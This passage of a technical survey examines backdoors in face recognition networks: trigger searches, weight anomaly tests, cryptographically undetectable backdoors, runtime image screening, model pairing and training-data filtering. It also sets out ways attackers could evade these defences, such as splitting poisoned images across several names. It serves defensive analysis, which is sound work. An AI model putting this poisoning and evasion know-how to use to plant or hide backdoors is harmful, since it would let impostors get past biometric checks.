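The basic search looks for a pattern that works on everybody, so it misses a one-to-one backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggested searching separately for each pair of people, which worked on handwritten digits. On the YouTube network, the 5.2-hour search would take 1,283 times as long, or about nine months. They proposed a shortcut but didn't test it in detail. The client would also need photographs of the impostor, whom it may never have met.

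### Searching for hats and sunglasses

A reconstructed pattern may not look like anything a person could wear, so Raj and colleagues added a second step that looks for a real object resembling it. Their program computes a pattern for the target's name from 200 clean photographs, with an extra term in the loss that favours solid shapes over scattered dots. Then, for each of 50 pictures of sunglasses, hats, masks, false moustaches and bow ties, it finds the position and size that best match the pattern and pastes the object there on test photographs. It ranks the objects by how often they make the network give the target's name.

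They tried this on 50 DeepID networks, each with 1,283 names and a backdoor planted with 500 poisoned images that had an accessory digitally added. In 37 of the networks (74%), the first five guesses included the right type of object in the right colour. Brute force, which pastes every object at many positions and sizes, succeeded in 28 (56%). After the team added pictures of 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the success rates fell to 68% for their method and 38% for brute force.

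These results assume that the client already knows the target's name and that its collection of accessories contains something like the trigger. The collection would not include a beige sticky note, for example. But the match doesn't have to be exact, because a backdoor often responds to similar objects, just as hats set off the bandana backdoor. In 92% of the networks, the search found an object that worked on more than 80% of faces, whether or not it was the attacker's trigger. Backdoors that required two objects at once, such as a hat and a bow tie, were harder to identify, and the right pair was among the first five guesses for only two networks out of ten.

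A client who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has to repeat the search for every name, and treat the network as compromised if any object works on too many faces. Raj and colleagues tested this on ten clean and ten backdoored networks. With the cutoff at 80% of faces, they detected an average of 94% of the backdoored networks over ten repetitions, but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, a flagged network would have only about a 2% chance of having one.

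The team interprets the false alarms as accidental backdoors. That is reasonable, since a network that identifies most people in a red hat as the same person is unsafe whoever caused it. But a client couldn't use the result to accuse its supplier of planting a backdoor.

### What is left when there are no names

An open-set extractor has no list of names to search. Unnervik writes in his thesis that researchers have given little or no attention to detecting backdoors in such networks.

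As a workaround, a client with 200 employees could train a temporary classifying layer on their embeddings, with one class per employee, and run Neural Cleanse on the result. An all-to-one backdoor gives everyone wearing the trigger nearly the same embedding, so the temporary layer would identify them all as the employee with the closest embedding. Neural Cleanse should then find an unusually small pattern that makes the network identify anyone as that employee. This might work against a patch, but Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse only on networks that already had named classes.

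The client could also drop the names and search for the smallest pattern that makes different people match. For photographs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of $n$ people, it would minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos\bigl(f(x_i'),f(x_j')\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}$$

where $x_i'$ is the photograph with the pattern added and $f$ now outputs an embedding. The result is a single size, with no other names to compare it with. Every extractor has such a pattern, because people match if the same picture covers all their faces, and the printed face covering in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* needs only part of the face. The client would have to know how small the pattern can get on clean extractors of the same design. DECREE, the detector for self-supervised encoders, uses a fixed cutoff instead, and the backdoored encoder in *FIDA* narrowly escaped it.

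### Comparing the weights with those of clean networks

The client can test the network's weights without any names or a guess about the trigger. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) had the client train a set of clean networks. Their weights differ slightly because training shuffles the images and makes other random choices. A statistical model describes these differences, and the client rejects the delivered network if its weights are too improbable under that model.

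They tested this on FaceNet, using the layer that turns 1,792 internal values into a 512-number embedding. They treated the layer as 1,792 lists of 512 weights, compressed each list to 76 numbers, and fitted a mixture of bell curves to the lists from 18 clean networks. They then scored 12 other clean networks and 22 with one-to-one backdoors, whose triggers ranged from a small eyebrow to a large checkerboard. Every backdoored network was less probable under this mixture than every clean one, so some threshold would have sorted them all correctly. The false alarm rate is still uncertain because the test included only 12 clean networks. Even if the rate were 22%, there would be a one in 20 chance of seeing no false alarms.

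The test was also easier than a real client's task, because all the networks started from the same published weights and the team retrained only the last layers. Unnervik and Marcel found that the clean networks ended up with very similar weights and took this to mean that separate training runs converge, but the shared starting point could explain the similarity just as well. Networks trained from scratch can do the same job with quite different weights, so a clean network from a supplier might look abnormal.

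A buyer of pretrained weights who has no clean training data can't use the method. It suits a client who owns clean data and pays someone else to train on it, but a client who has trained 18 clean networks of the same design could use one of them instead of the delivered network. Checking the rank of the last layer can reveal basic weight surgery and requires no reference networks.

An open-set client would keep the attacked layer, so this approach is more relevant than a search through names. However, the team trained the backdoored networks for closed-set classification. They also knew which layer to examine, whereas a client might have to repeat the analysis on several. In his thesis, Unnervik later examined three layers, one at a time.

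### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better search or more clean networks might fix some of these problems. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether there are backdoors that no practical test can find. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube.

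"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier if the client can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attack uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The attacker adds a checking routine beside the network, which reads part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the network's answer. The client would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the tampered network's answer differs from the original's.

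A similar routine could presumably make a face extractor output a victim's embedding. But the signature consists of exact pixel values, which a camera would alter, so the attacker would normally have to submit an image file. Error-correcting codes could make the signature tolerate some noise. A client with the weights has a better chance of finding this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking routine from someone who reads the network.

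Their proofs for a client who can read every weight cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and stay fixed during training. In one design, the network's answer is

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker draws the lists $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the answer flips.

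Detecting the pattern in the weights is at least as hard for the client as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A second design replaces the cosine with ReLU, a simpler function, and its proof relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph. The difficulty of both problems is assumed, and a fast method for solving either one would invalidate the guarantee that depends on it.

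The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so proof that the trainer used the right data and program would not reveal the backdoor. The attack also needs no special cryptographic software. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built the cosine version with standard numerical libraries.

However, the secret pattern may give the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without it can efficiently find alterations that work better than the attacker's. If so, the cosine network is easy to fool whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

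### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor for deep networks, including ones that output embeddings. The first layer must be a matrix of random numbers that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The attacker picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s and draws each row of the matrix so that the products of its entries with the pattern's sum to nearly zero.

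For example, the matrix row (1.2, 0.9, 0.3) turns three pixels of brightness 100, 120 and 90 into 120 + 108 + 27 = 255. Adding the secret pattern (1, −1, −1) changes the pixels to 101, 119 and 89, which give 121.2 + 107.1 + 26.7 = 255 again. The first layer's output stays the same, so the embedding does too. The team proved that if the first layer compresses the input enough, even unlimited computing power would hardly help a client tell the tampered matrix from an honest one. Finding any such pair of inputs without the secret pattern would require solving a hard lattice problem.

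They demonstrated the backdoor on pictures of clothing, using a network whose first layer turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers. Their bound on how well anyone could detect the tampering grows with the square root of 256/784, a value of about 0.57, so it may guarantee little at this size. They leave the exact figure to later work.

Of all the proofs, this one comes closest to covering face extractors, but its backdoor would not help an impostor. The secret pattern makes a picture match an altered copy of itself, which a face recognition system should accept anyway. It does not bring two different people's embeddings closer together. Another difference is that commonly used extractors train their first layer.

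Choudhary and colleagues backdoored ordinary trained classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, by adding a weak signal to some of the weights in the final layers and covering it with random noise. They proved that no efficient test can tell such a network from a copy with only the noise added, under the same kind of assumption as the 2022 proof for ReLU networks. On small pictures of objects, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and Neural Cleanse and two other trigger searches did little better than guessing.

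Honest training doesn't normally end with adding noise to the weights, so despite that proof, a test that detects the noise could still catch the attacker. Choudhary and colleagues would call such a test unsound, since the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original and has no backdoor, but a cautious client might prefer to reject both the noisy copy and the backdoored network. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful client could notice. The team tested only closed-set classifiers, none of them for faces.

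*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) is another attempt to extend the 2022 work to modern networks. Bogdanov and colleagues say its evidence is that its backdoors resisted several defences in experiments. They mention another approach that scrambles the network's program so that nobody can work out what it does, but consider it far from practical.

### Two replies to the theory

A data provider can't hide a backdoor as well as someone who controls the weights can. Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned data. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a program that recognises it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoning fails.

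This is little help to a client who has never seen the trigger. The client might need about 2,900 triggered images to reconstruct the backdoor that Le Roux and colleagues planted at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. Kaneko's proof covers only reconstructing a trigger, which he separates from detecting that a backdoor exists, and his experiments used language models.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, using only the network's answers. The correct answers must have a suitable structure. For example, if the correct answer $f(x)$ were a linear function of the input, then $f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$ for any $r$, so the client could choose $r$ at random and submit $x+r$ and $r$ instead of $x$. The network would never receive the triggered input. Face recognition has no obvious rule like this, because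 a photograph with random values added to its pixels no longer shows who the person is.

### What the proofs mean for face extractors

No proof that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who reads the weights covers a face extractor whose layers were all trained with a margin loss. The backdoors researchers have planted in such extractors have not been proven undetectable, so better tests may still find them. Passing today's tests is weak evidence that an extractor is clean because researchers have hardly tried those tests on extractors, not because detection is impossible.

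The signature attack is a more general problem because it doesn't depend on the network's design. A client can't rule it out by testing the network on images, even if every answer is correct. A client with the weights can check that the network contains only the layers in its published design, and ask the supplier to explain anything extra. That may not always be enough, since Goldwasser and colleagues built signature-checking routines out of ordinary network layers and think an attacker could sometimes hide them.

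## Can triggered images be caught while the system runs?

A client who can't find a backdoor by examining the network can still check incoming images for triggers, because an attacker who relies on a trigger has to show it to the system. Several defences check images using only the network's outputs, so they could help a client who has neither the training data nor the weights. STRIP needs class probabilities, and model pairing needs embeddings. TrueBiometric looks for triggers with separate AI models, without using the recognition network. SentiNet and Februus also need gradients, which the client can calculate only if it has the weights.

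### Blending, cutting out and repainting

A trigger that works on any face will often still work after someone blends the photograph with another picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this strength of all-to-one backdoors into a test. Their program blends each incoming image with $N$ clean ones, runs the blends through the classifier and calculates their average entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

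Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to name $i$ for blend $n$. If it gives each of four names 25%, the entropy is 2. If it gives one name 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24. Blending normally spreads the probability across names, so low entropy suggests a trigger. The client sets the cutoff using clean images alone, for example at the value that 1% of them fall below.

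With that cutoff, STRIP caught at least 98.15% of triggered images of digits, objects and road signs. With face images, it caught at most 30% for any one trigger in *FaceHack*, which used the same cutoff, and at most 41% in the tests by Wenger and colleagues, who allowed 5% false alarms.

STRIP can't be applied to an extractor without modification, because an extractor outputs no probabilities. A client could instead measure how far the embedding moves when the image changes. SymND does this by adding noise to the image, but *FIDA* trained its encoder to evade SymND.

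*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) looks for the part of an image that decides the classifier's output, using Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to map the regions that contributed most. The program cuts out the strongest region, pastes it onto 100 clean photographs and counts how many then get the same name as the original image. A large region could cause mistakes just by covering the face, so the program also pastes noise in the same shape and checks whether the classifier stays confident.

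SentiNet was tested on the VGG-Face network from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, whose trigger is a computed square in the corner of the image. The trigger worked in 368 of 400 photographs, and SentiNet caught 365 of these. It wrongly flagged one of 400 clean photographs. Each check takes about 2.5 seconds, which is slow for a busy gate. A solid square in a fixed corner is about the easiest trigger to cut out. When Sun and colleagues used generated make-up as the trigger, the saliency maps highlighted the face in general.

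In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) repair the image instead of rejecting it. Their program uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influenced the classifier's decision, then removes it. A second network, trained on unlabelled photographs, paints in what was probably underneath. They tested the program on a classifier that recognises 170 people, using a face tattoo and flag badges on clothing as triggers, all added digitally. In the main face test, repainting cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 91.86% to 91.79%. It worked less well on a trigger designed for only 50 of the 170 people, cutting the success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%.

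Grad-CAM starts from a class score, which an extractor doesn't have. The client could use the similarity to the matched person's stored embedding instead, but this could cause errors on honest photographs. Extractors seem to rely heavily on the eyes and nose, so SentiNet might paste an honest user's eyes and nose onto other faces, which might then match the user and raise a false alarm. Februus might repaint those features. Its classifier only had to pick the right name out of 170 after repainting, whereas a matcher needs the repainted face to stay within a strict threshold of the enrolled one. Neither team tested its defence on an extractor.

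### Comparing two networks

Unnervik and colleagues designed model pairing for models that output embeddings. They run each image through two extractors and check whether the two embeddings represent the same person. If one extractor has a backdoor, the trigger changes that extractor's embedding, while the other should still output an embedding of the person in the image.

The client can't compare the two embeddings directly, because each network arranges faces in its own way. But earlier research found that a linear map can convert one face network's embeddings into a good approximation of another's. If $e_p$ is the embedding from the first network (the probe) and $e_r$ the embedding from the second (the reference), the agreement score is

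$$\text{score}=\cos\bigl(We_p+c,\;e_r\bigr)$$

where training chooses the matrix $W$ and the list of numbers $c$ to make the score as high as possible on clean faces. This took about 13,000 unlabelled photographs and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics processor. The client flags any image whose score falls below a threshold.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the reference network arranged faces as the probe does, but rotated by a quarter turn. $W$ would then turn $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. If the probe gives the impostor's ordinary face the embedding (1, 0), $W$ turns it into (0, 1). The reference network also outputs (0, 1), so the score is 1. When the impostor wears the trigger, the probe outputs the victim's embedding, (0, 1), which $W$ turns into (−1, 0). The reference network still outputs (0, 1), so the score drops to 0.

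The experiments used two architectures, FaceNet and MobileFaceNet. The team trained the FaceNets on almost 500,000 photographs of about 10,000 people. The MobileFaceNet came ready-made from the InsightFace project and was apparently trained on 42 million photographs of 600,000 people. Only the FaceNets had backdoors, all of them one-to-one. To plant one, the team copied an impostor's training photographs, added a trigger to the copies and relabelled them as the victim. The trigger was either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small white square in the middle of the face.

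The checkerboard trigger worked 98.7% of the time on average, but the small square worked only 39.4% of the time. The team kept a network only if it scored at least 80% on each of four measures: overall accuracy, attack success, and recognition of the impostor and of the victim without the trigger. That left 29 backdoored networks, 23 with the checkerboard and six with the square.

The next table shows the share of triggered images that the pairs missed when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5%, 1% or 0.1% of clean faces. Each cell gives the average result, with the worst in brackets. The average covers both triggers, and both directions of translation where the team tested both.

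| A backdoored FaceNet paired with | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean FaceNet | 2.2% (4.4%) | 6.6% (13.2%) | 35.5% (47.4%) |
| A FaceNet with a different backdoor | 2.8% (3.6%) | 21.7% (31.2%) | 59.7% (76.5%) |
| InsightFace | 6.5% (12.8%) | 37.9% (49.3%) | 81.0% (91.3%) |

Across all the pairs, the miss rate was at most 12.78% at the 5% setting and averaged 22.13% at the 1% setting. It reached 91.25% at the 0.1% setting, where Unnervik and colleagues call the method unusable.

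InsightFace was the worst model to pair with, although it is the most realistic choice for a client who buys from two unrelated suppliers. The FaceNets were all trained on the same photographs, so they probably agree more closely on ordinary faces, which makes a disagreement easier to notice.

Some of the triggered images that the agreement check misses may be harmless. Unnervik and colleagues selected their networks for their performance as classifiers, and found that in some of them the trigger failed to move the impostor's embedding close to the victim's. Such an image passes the check, but the system wouldn't match it to the victim. The team expects a more effective backdoor to be easier to detect, because it moves the embedding further. They don't report what share of triggered images both match the victim and pass the check, which is the figure a client needs most.

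An attacker who knows about the check could try to evade it by moving the impostor's embedding halfway to the victim's. If the two embeddings are at right angles, the halfway point has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which is enough to match the victim at a threshold of 0.6 and might also pass as agreement with the other network. Merging two people by weight surgery moves both to such a halfway point, so model pairing could miss it too. The team tested neither case.

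### False alarms at a gate

At a border gate that photographs 10,000 travellers a day, the three settings would produce about 500, 100 and 10 false alarms. If an officer spends two minutes on each, checking them would take almost 17 hours a day at the 5% setting, a little over three hours at 1% and 20 minutes at 0.1%. The 0.1% setting is easy to staff, but the pairs missed 59% of triggered images on average at that setting.

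The 1% setting might suit an airport, since after an alarm the officer only has to compare the traveller with the passport. But attackers are presumably rare. If one came each month, the officers would handle about 3,000 false alarms that month and have a roughly 78% chance of catching the attacker, and they might stop taking the alarms seriously. An office with 300 people entering each day would have only three false alarms a day.

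False alarm rates at a real gate could be higher, because Unnervik and colleagues measured them on photographs from Flickr, and a gate has different cameras and lighting. The client would have to set the threshold again with its own images. Unusual objects on the face also cause alarms. Pairs with no backdoor flagged between 13% and 31% of triggered photographs at the 5% setting, and at most 4.2% at the 1% setting. A traveller with a plaster on the cheek might therefore set off the alarm more often than others.

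Running a second network roughly doubles the computing needed for feature extraction. This adds little time if each network takes about 15 milliseconds, as the larger ArcFace network does, but the client also has to obtain and maintain the second network. An alarm doesn't show which of the two has the backdoor. Unnervik and colleagues suggest adding a third network to identify it, but haven't tested this.

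A client of a hosted service may receive only similarity scores. The client could calculate embeddings from these scores with Paik and colleagues' method, and the matrix $W$ could absorb the unknown rotation. But the client would probably have to pay for hundreds of comparisons for every new photograph.

### When both networks have the same backdoor

Unnervik and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to put a backdoor with the same trigger and people into networks from two suppliers. When they tested two backdoored FaceNets, the backdoors were different. But suppliers often train on the same public datasets, so one poisoned dataset could give both networks the same backdoor. If both learn from MS1MV2 that a patch of coloured dots identifies a certain person, both will place anyone wearing the patch near that person. The linear map matches that person's place in one network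 to their place in the other, so the two networks would agree and no alarm would be raised.

The client therefore needs networks trained on different data. Buying from different companies does not ensure this, and suppliers may not disclose what they trained on. Separate data also seems to make the check less sensitive, judging by the results with InsightFace.

Model pairing should also work against all-to-one attacks if only one network has the backdoor. Unnervik and colleagues list these attacks as compatible with their method, and Le Roux and colleagues suppose the same, but neither team tested it. The reasoning is sound for a small trigger. Only the backdoored network would move the wearers' embeddings together, so most wearers should get a low score. The check could catch the attack either when the accomplice enrols or when the impostor arrives.

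The effect of large triggers is harder to predict. A sticky note held in front of the face hides features that the clean network needs, so the clean network's embedding would change as well. Stripes also affect clean extractors, and if they affect two networks similarly, the networks' outputs could match and still let an impostor in.

### Asking vision-language models to look for triggers

A person can often see a sticker or a strange patch in a photograph without knowing anything about the recognition network. TrueBiometric, the defence proposed in *From Detection to Correction*, uses five vision-language models (AI models that can answer questions about pictures) to look for such signs. The models were Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1. The researchers gave each the same instructions to look for stickers, unnatural make-up, accessories that seemed digitally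 inserted, grain and hidden watermarks. An image counted as triggered if at least three models reported something suspicious.

The tests used 100 images from each of two face datasets, PubFig and Labelled Faces in the Wild (LFW), as well as 100 pictures of objects. The results for faces were:

| | PubFig | LFW |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered images missed by the vote | 0 of 10 | 0 of 17 |
| Clean images flagged by the vote | 5 of 90 | 1 of 83 |
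| Clean images flagged by GPT-4.1 alone | 0 of 90 | 0 of 83 |
| Clean images flagged by Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 43 of 90 | 6 of 83 |

GPT-4.1 alone also missed none of the triggered faces, so it did better than the vote. The test included only 27 triggered faces, so the true miss rate could still be about 10%. At the gate with 10,000 travellers, the false alarm rates would mean about 120 to 560 false alarms a day. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

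This method works the same way for closed-set and open-set systems because it doesn't use the recognition network's output. At a gate, however, the client would have to make 50,000 requests a day and send every traveller's face to outside companies, which could be slow and raises privacy concerns. The researchers also read the models' answers and sorted them into "clean" and "poisoned" by hand, which a working system would have to automate.

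They tested only *MakeupAttack* and Hidden Trigger Backdoor, a clean-label attack that uses a patch. They did not test real objects in front of a camera, and their instructions cover hats and glasses only if these look digitally inserted or inconsistent. Real sunglasses would look normal, as would a smile or an impostor whose own face is the trigger.

### The correction step

TrueBiometric then tries to correct each flagged image so that the system can still recognise the person. The researchers first asked the vision-language models to redraw the faces without the triggers, but the models changed people's features or refused. They turned to a method that adjusts the pixels step by step:

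$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Proj}\bigl[x_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is a classifier trained only on clean images, $y$ is the person's correct name, $L$ is the classification loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\operatorname{Proj}$ keeps every pixel within a set distance of its original value. Each of the 200 steps makes the classifier more likely to output the correct name. The researchers report that this worked on every triggered image.

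That success rate is little evidence about the defence, because the program changes the image until the classifier outputs the target answer. The changes are also large, with the most altered pixel moving by an average of 22% of the full brightness range on PubFig and 33% on LFW. Attackers use the same procedure to create adversarial examples, and with changes this large it could probably make the classifier output a wrong name just as easily.

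The correction also requires the person's correct name, which is what the system is supposed to determine. If a gate used the name on the passport, it would adjust an impostor's photograph to look more like the passport's owner. And a client who already has a clean classifier with the right names could use it in place of the suspicious network. Detection is still useful without the correction, since the client can ask a flagged person to take off whatever caused the alarm and try again.

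### Screening photographs at enrolment

An all-to-one attack on an open-set system needs an accomplice, so at least one of the client's enrolment images must contain the trigger. Checking those images is much easier than checking everyone at the door. A company that enrols 200 people a year could use model pairing at the 5% setting and expect about ten false alarms a year, each requiring one new photograph. It could also use slow methods, such as querying several vision-language models, or have a member of staff look at every picture. An automatic quality check can't replace that inspection by a person.

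The client could also compare the enrolment photograph with an earlier one, such as the person's passport photograph. An accomplice who enrols with a sticky note gets the reserved embedding, which should rarely match a passport photograph taken without the note. This check needs only a match score, so it would work with a hosted service. It would miss the attack if the attacker could add the trigger to both images, for example where people upload their own files. It would also reject some honest people, because passport photographs can be ten years old. There seems to be no published test of this check, or of enrolment screening in general, as a defence against backdoors.

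Rules about accessories do not cover triggers made with facial expressions. *FaceHack* notes that automated immigration systems usually tell people to take off hats and glasses and move hair away from the face, but give no instructions about expressions. An accomplice could therefore enrol with raised eyebrows without breaking a rule. The client can ask for a neutral expression, as passport offices do, or take several photographs with different expressions and check that they match one another.

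To screen people who enrolled earlier, the client needs their original photographs. Rekognition doesn't keep these, so the client has to store them itself, and privacy law may limit for how long. A client without the photographs could ask everyone to enrol again under supervision.

Screening could also catch the stripes left by a flickering lamp, but not a one-to-one backdoor or the master key attack. In both attacks, the victims enrol honestly, so the client cannot detect anything until the impostor arrives.

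## Can a backdoor be prevented in training or removed afterwards?

Screening images leaves the backdoor in the network, where it still works for anyone the client fails to catch. A client could instead filter poisoned images out of the training data, or retrain a delivered network to remove the backdoor. Filtering requires the training images and control of the training, so it suits a client who buys photographs and trains its own network. Retraining requires the network's weights and some clean photographs of faces. A client who has outsourced both data and training may have no clean photographs, and a client of a hosted service also lacks the weights, so neither can do much alone.

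### Looking for odd photographs under one name

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both start with a network trained on the suspicious data. The client runs the training photographs through it, one name at a time, and records the network's values just before the final layer. If some photographs labelled as the director show other people wearing a sticker, their values may differ from those of photographs that do show the director.

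Activation clustering splits the photographs under each name into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction $v$ in which the values vary most and gives each photograph a score,

$$\text{score}_i=\bigl((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the photograph's list of internal values and $\bar r$ is the average list for that name. The client discards the photographs with the highest scores and trains again.

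Suppose ten photographs are filed under the director's name. Nine show the director and lie at 0 along $v$, and one shows an accountant with the sticker and lies at 10. The average is 1, so the director's photographs each score 1 and the accountant's scores 81. But if nine show people with the sticker and only one shows the director, the average is 9. The sticker photographs then each score 1 and the director's scores 81, so the client would discard the only real photograph of the director.

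Face recognition experiments have often tested the defences in this second situation. Sun and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images when they tested spectral signatures against make-up triggers. One of their datasets had 62 people, so if all the poisoned images carried the target's name, they made up about 87% of the images with that name. This test, like those by Wenger and colleagues, therefore provides little evidence of how well the defences work against attacks that poison only a few images.

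The problem is even worse for the extractors that Le Roux and colleagues attacked. At the lowest poisoning rate that succeeded, they put about 2,900 triggered images under one name, while an average person in MS1MV2 has 68 photographs. About 98% of the images under that name would be poisoned, and spectral signatures would tend to discard the genuine ones. Counting the images under each name would work better, because that person would have over 40 times the average number, or over 4,000 times at the 5% rate used in the main attacks.

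The two methods should work better on antispoofing networks. An attacker relabels spoofs as "live", a label that already covers many genuine images, so the poisoned images are more likely to be a minority of that class. Le Roux and colleagues recommend protecting antispoofing networks with defences developed for classifiers, but they didn't test any.

### Adding noise to suspicious photographs

Discarding suspicious photographs can hurt accuracy when a dataset is small, so *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* proposes keeping them and adding random noise to them before training. A separate network, trained on clean and poisoned images, flags the suspicious photographs. The method adds more noise to those that differ most from the average photograph under the same name. The noise is meant to hide the attacker's changes while leaving enough of the face to learn from.

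The researchers tested this on 12 people from Labelled Faces in the Wild, with Colin Powell as the impostor and George W. Bush as the victim. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4%. It may have worked better than that, because the remaining successes could be recognition errors unrelated to the backdoor. Networks trained without poisoning mistook ordinary photographs of Powell for Bush 21% to 31% of the time.

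However, the test favoured the defence, because the team trained the detecting network on images poisoned by the attacker's own method, which a client wouldn't know. The attack also depended heavily on the choice of face network. It always succeeded on AlexNet, an old design that the team chose because it was vulnerable, but only 5.6% of the time on a ResNet with all its layers trained. The ResNet was also slightly more accurate, so a client could have avoided most of the attack by choosing it.

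Two of the same researchers later worked on TrueBiometric, the defence in *From Detection to Correction*. It can screen training images as well as images submitted for recognition. It queries five vision-language models about each image, so screening MS1MV2 would take 29 million requests. The correction step also needs a classifier trained only on clean images, but the paper assumes that the client has no dataset it knows to be clean. A client could skip that step and discard the flagged photographs, but at the false alarm rates measured on faces, it would lose between 1% and 6% of its clean data.

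### Dropping the people a network learns fastest

Le Roux and colleagues designed Early Identity Pruning, a defence for open-set extractors. Extractors trained from scratch on poisoned data tend to learn the trigger before they learn ordinary faces, so an identity that the network learns unusually early may be the attacker's.

The defence runs during ordinary training. For each photograph, the program records whether the network's classifying layer assigned the right name. Every 500 batches, it removes the name with the highest accuracy, along with all its photographs, and resets the counts. It stops after removing ten names. With 1,024 images per batch, one pass through MS1MV2 takes about 5,700 batches, so the last removal comes before the end of the first pass.

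The team tested this on GhostFaceNet, IRSE50, MobileFaceNet, ResNet50 and RobFaceNet. On all five, the attack success rate was zero after batch 3,000, by which time the program had removed at most six names. The team reports that the protected extractors were about as accurate as normally trained ones, which is plausible because ten people are only about 0.01% of the 85,000 in the dataset.

The published algorithm's formula mistakenly removes the name with the lowest accuracy, whereas the text describes removing the one with the highest. Early in training, the network misidentifies almost everyone, so anyone who copied the formula would remove an arbitrary honest person and keep the poisoned name. The team's program presumably used the highest accuracy, since the backdoors disappeared.

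Le Roux and colleagues suggest that networks learn a simple trigger faster than the fine details of a face. Another possible explanation is that the network might learn any name first if it appeared as often as the poisoned one. At a 5% poisoning rate, the poisoned name appears about 25,600 times in 500 batches, and an average person's name only six times. If the team used 5% here, as in its main attacks, the result doesn't show whether the defence would catch an attacker who poisons only 0.05% of the images. At that rate, the poisoned name would appear about 256 times in 500 batches, which is still far more than average.

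Early Identity Pruning may also fail when a client continues training a network that already recognises faces, which is how Le Roux and colleagues planted their main backdoors. Such a network may already be accurate on thousands of honest people when it is first trained on the trigger, so the poisoned name wouldn't stand out as one learned early. Le Roux and colleagues describe the defence only for training from scratch.

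An attacker who knows about the defence could also use eleven triggers, each with its own name and 2,900 images, so that one backdoor would remain even if the program removed ten of the names. This would require poisoning about 0.55% of MS1MV2. The client could respond by removing more names, since dropping 100 people would remove only about 0.1% of the dataset.

Using one trigger with many names would be harder to counter. If the attacker divides the triggered images at random among 20 names, even a network that recognises the trigger perfectly can choose the right name only about 5% of the time. The network would soon be more accurate on honest people, and the program would start removing them instead. Le Roux and colleagues haven't reported a test of the defence against either version.

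### Limiting the number of photographs per person

Le Roux and colleagues also advise clients to use large datasets with many people and to limit the number of photographs of each person, because in their tests the attack worked at a poisoning rate of 0.05% and failed at 0.01%. In MS1MV2, 0.01% is about 580 images, so a limit of 500 photographs per person would keep each name to at most 0.0086% of the dataset, below the rate at which the attack failed.

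The client can limit the number of photographs per name without knowing which are poisoned. If a name has 2,900 triggered images and 68 genuine ones, and the client keeps 500 at random, about 490 of those will still carry the trigger. That should be too few to plant the backdoor. A limit of 1,000 would be less certain to work, because the team tested no poisoning rate between 0.01% and 0.05%.

A limit is harder to use with a smaller dataset. In a set of 500,000 photographs of 10,000 people, 0.01% is 50 photographs, which is also the average per person, so a limit that low would discard much of the legitimate data. A limit of 500 might protect this dataset too if the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, but the published tests don't show which matters more.

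The attacker can get around the limit by spreading one trigger over several names. With a limit of 500 photographs per name and an average of 68 genuine ones, each name has room for 432 poisoned ones, so the attacker could fit 2,900 under seven names. The network would probably place triggered faces between those seven people in the embedding space. Wearers of the trigger would still match one another, which is all the two-step attack requires.

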